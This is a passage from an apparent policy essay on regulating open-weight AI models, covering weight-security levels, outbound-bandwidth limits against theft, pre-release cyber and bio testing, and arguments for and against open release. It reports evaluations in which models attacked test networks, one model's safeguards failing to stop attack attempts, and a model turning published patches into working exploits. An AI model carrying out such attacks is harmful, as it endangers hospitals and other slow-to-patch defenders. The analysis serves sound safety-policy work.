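Chip limits are more useful against large-scale attacks. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and the model completed The Last Ones, AISI's older test network, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker with 22 times the hardware needed for one attempt can make them all at once, while one who can make only one attempt at a time gives defenders more time to notice.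 Companies that rent out chips are also well placed to notice a new customer who asks for hundreds of them.

### Guarding weights to a graded standard

Developers that keep their weights private can protect them more strictly as capability rises. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest staff. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

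Defining a security level by the attacker it must stop suits weights better than listing locks and fences, because the necessary measures change as attackers improve. It also lets a drafter work from the threat model. If the danger is that a criminal group will use the model to attack hospitals, the weights need at least Level 3. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives a stricter example. If a model could guide someone through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer may keep the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot arrange this should not store the model at all, which makes this a true storage rule with a permitted quantity of zero for anyone below the required level.

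The size of the weights file offers little protection over a fast connection, but it becomes useful when the developer slows the connection. If a company lets data leave the computers that hold the weights at only 10 megabits a second, copying a terabyte takes more than nine days, and at one megabit a second it takes about three months. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data this way. A patient thief could still succeed, or an employee could walk out with a disk, so the limit gives monitoring more time to detect a theft but cannot replace it.

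A model's required security level should also determine whether the developer may publish its weights. If a model is dangerous enough that the developer has to keep the weights from criminals, the developer can't reasonably give them to everyone. A law that required Level 3 security for a capability but didn't regulate open release would punish a developer for storing the weights carelessly while allowing it to publish them deliberately.

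### Testing for a release that nobody can undo

Because nobody can recall open weights once they are released, a regulator should judge the release by the worst plausible conditions for as long as people might use the model. Testers should assume that the safeguards are gone and that a skilled group has paid to retrain the model, and should allow for cheaper chips and better scaffolding in later years. In the invented example used earlier to set grades, the released weights were 100 times over the limit, while a chat service with the same weights was well under it.

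OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking, and it still did not reach the High level. Their result depended on the budget and tools they chose, and an attacker in 2030 will have better ones, so such a test needs a large safety margin.

Outside testers have had less time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and found that the model was well below the leading US models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 browser tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its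 safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The institutes called these results preliminary and ran only a selection of their tests. Eleven days is too short for slower tests such as the laboratory trial with novices described earlier, which took eight weeks. A developer that followed Moonshot's timetable could therefore publish a model before anyone had learned whether it helped people grow a virus. A law could require weights to stay private until outside testers have finished, and set the testers a deadline so that they can't delay a release indefinitely.

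### Toxins, pathogens and published software

Some existing rules already deal with things that multiply, and they are closer to the problem of weights than storage limits are.

US rules on dangerous biological agents let a researcher keep up to one gram of ricin, or one milligram of botulinum toxin, without registering with the government. The bacteria and viruses covered by the same rules have no such allowance, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. Model weights are like these pathogens in that respect, but they are even easier to multiply, and the copies are exact.

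The pathogen rules also exclude certain weakened strains, unless someone restores their virulence. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a little like a weakened strain, since Moonshot removed part of what made it dangerous. The exclusion is reasonable for bacteria because restoring virulence takes skill and equipment, and most people who could do it work in laboratories that inspectors can visit, but anyone can retrain a downloaded model in private. A similar exclusion for weights would have to depend on evidence that the missing capability is difficult to restore, and Moonshot's comparison includes no measurement of that difficulty.

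Biosafety levels are the closest of these precedents to a conditional threshold. They run from 1 to 4, and the right level depends on the work as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, US guidance let laboratories test patients' swabs at Level 2 but recommended Level 3 for growing the virus. Anthropic modelled its original AI Safety Levels loosely on this system. The approach suits a hosted model, whose developer can allow one kind of work and block another, but not a downloaded one, because biosafety levels depend on a supervised room and people can run a copy of the weights anywhere without supervision.

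US export controls generally do not apply to unclassified software that is already public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open weights. A company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights, which would have spread the capability further than any single export. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

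The same department's June 2026 controls on Claude Fable 5 had more effect because Anthropic held the weights and could disable the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after that order. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the suspension made developers and businesses worry about relying on US models. A company that builds its products on open weights doesn't have that worry, because no government can recall them.

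In October, China proposed export controls of its own. The Indian Express reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict AI tools that find software flaws. China will have to decide whether posting weights on a public website counts as an export. If it does, developers of models like GLM-5.3 might need permission to publish. Otherwise, the controls will have the same gap as the American ones.

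### The case for open release

AISI lists several benefits of open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, so patients' data never leaves the building. A company can adapt the model to its work and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study how the model works inside, which some safety research requires. Supporters of open release accept that nobody can recall the weights, but they have three replies to the argument that this makes release too dangerous.

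The first argument is that a regulator should count only the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already get. This is correct in principle. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved one more task than it did on Moonshot's test, so the new release added little to the danger from hacking. GLM-5.3 is harder to defend in this way, because it solved five more tasks than Kimi K3. The argument can therefore support some releases and count against others, provided that each release is compared with weights that are already public.

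Under any choice of baseline, the argument also lets the least careful developer set the standard for all the others, since each dangerous release makes the next one look harmless. It does not support the first developer to publish a new danger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the US government's voluntary reviews do not appear to cover open models so far, so that first developer might face no review. A single national law would not solve this, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models and people in any country can download them.

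Defenders also gain from open release. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Moonshot makes a similar point about old software that rarely gets a security review. Hosted models with standard safeguards refuse most advanced security work, and a company under attack may not have time to apply for an exception.

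Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. An experiment by Epoch AI supports him. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes showed where the flaws were. A browser maker can respond by sending out updates faster, but hospitals with old equipment often can't update quickly. Open release therefore helps skilled defenders most and leaves the slowest ones worse off.

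The third reply is that powerful models will spread anyway, so society should focus on adapting. A Lawfare commentary calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." It urges governments instead to strengthen their own and companies' cybersecurity and to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The lag measurements suggest that this forecast is roughly right for hacking capability.

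Even so, a delay of four to seven months has some value. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview were finding flaws faster than they could fix them, so releasing a similar open model earlier would have left less time for repairs. Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually, which is consistent with a rule that delays each release until the most exposed organisations have installed their updates. Adaptation is a reason to prepare for release, but it has little bearing on whether a particular model should come out in August or the following spring.

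The argument also depends on the hazard. Software makers can write and distribute a patch within weeks, so a few months' warning helps them. Developing, testing and producing a vaccine usually takes much longer, and deaths in the meantime can't be reversed. A six-month head start would achieve very little against weights that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic pathogen. The fixed limit should therefore apply to publishing those weights even if another developer is expected to publish something similar soon.
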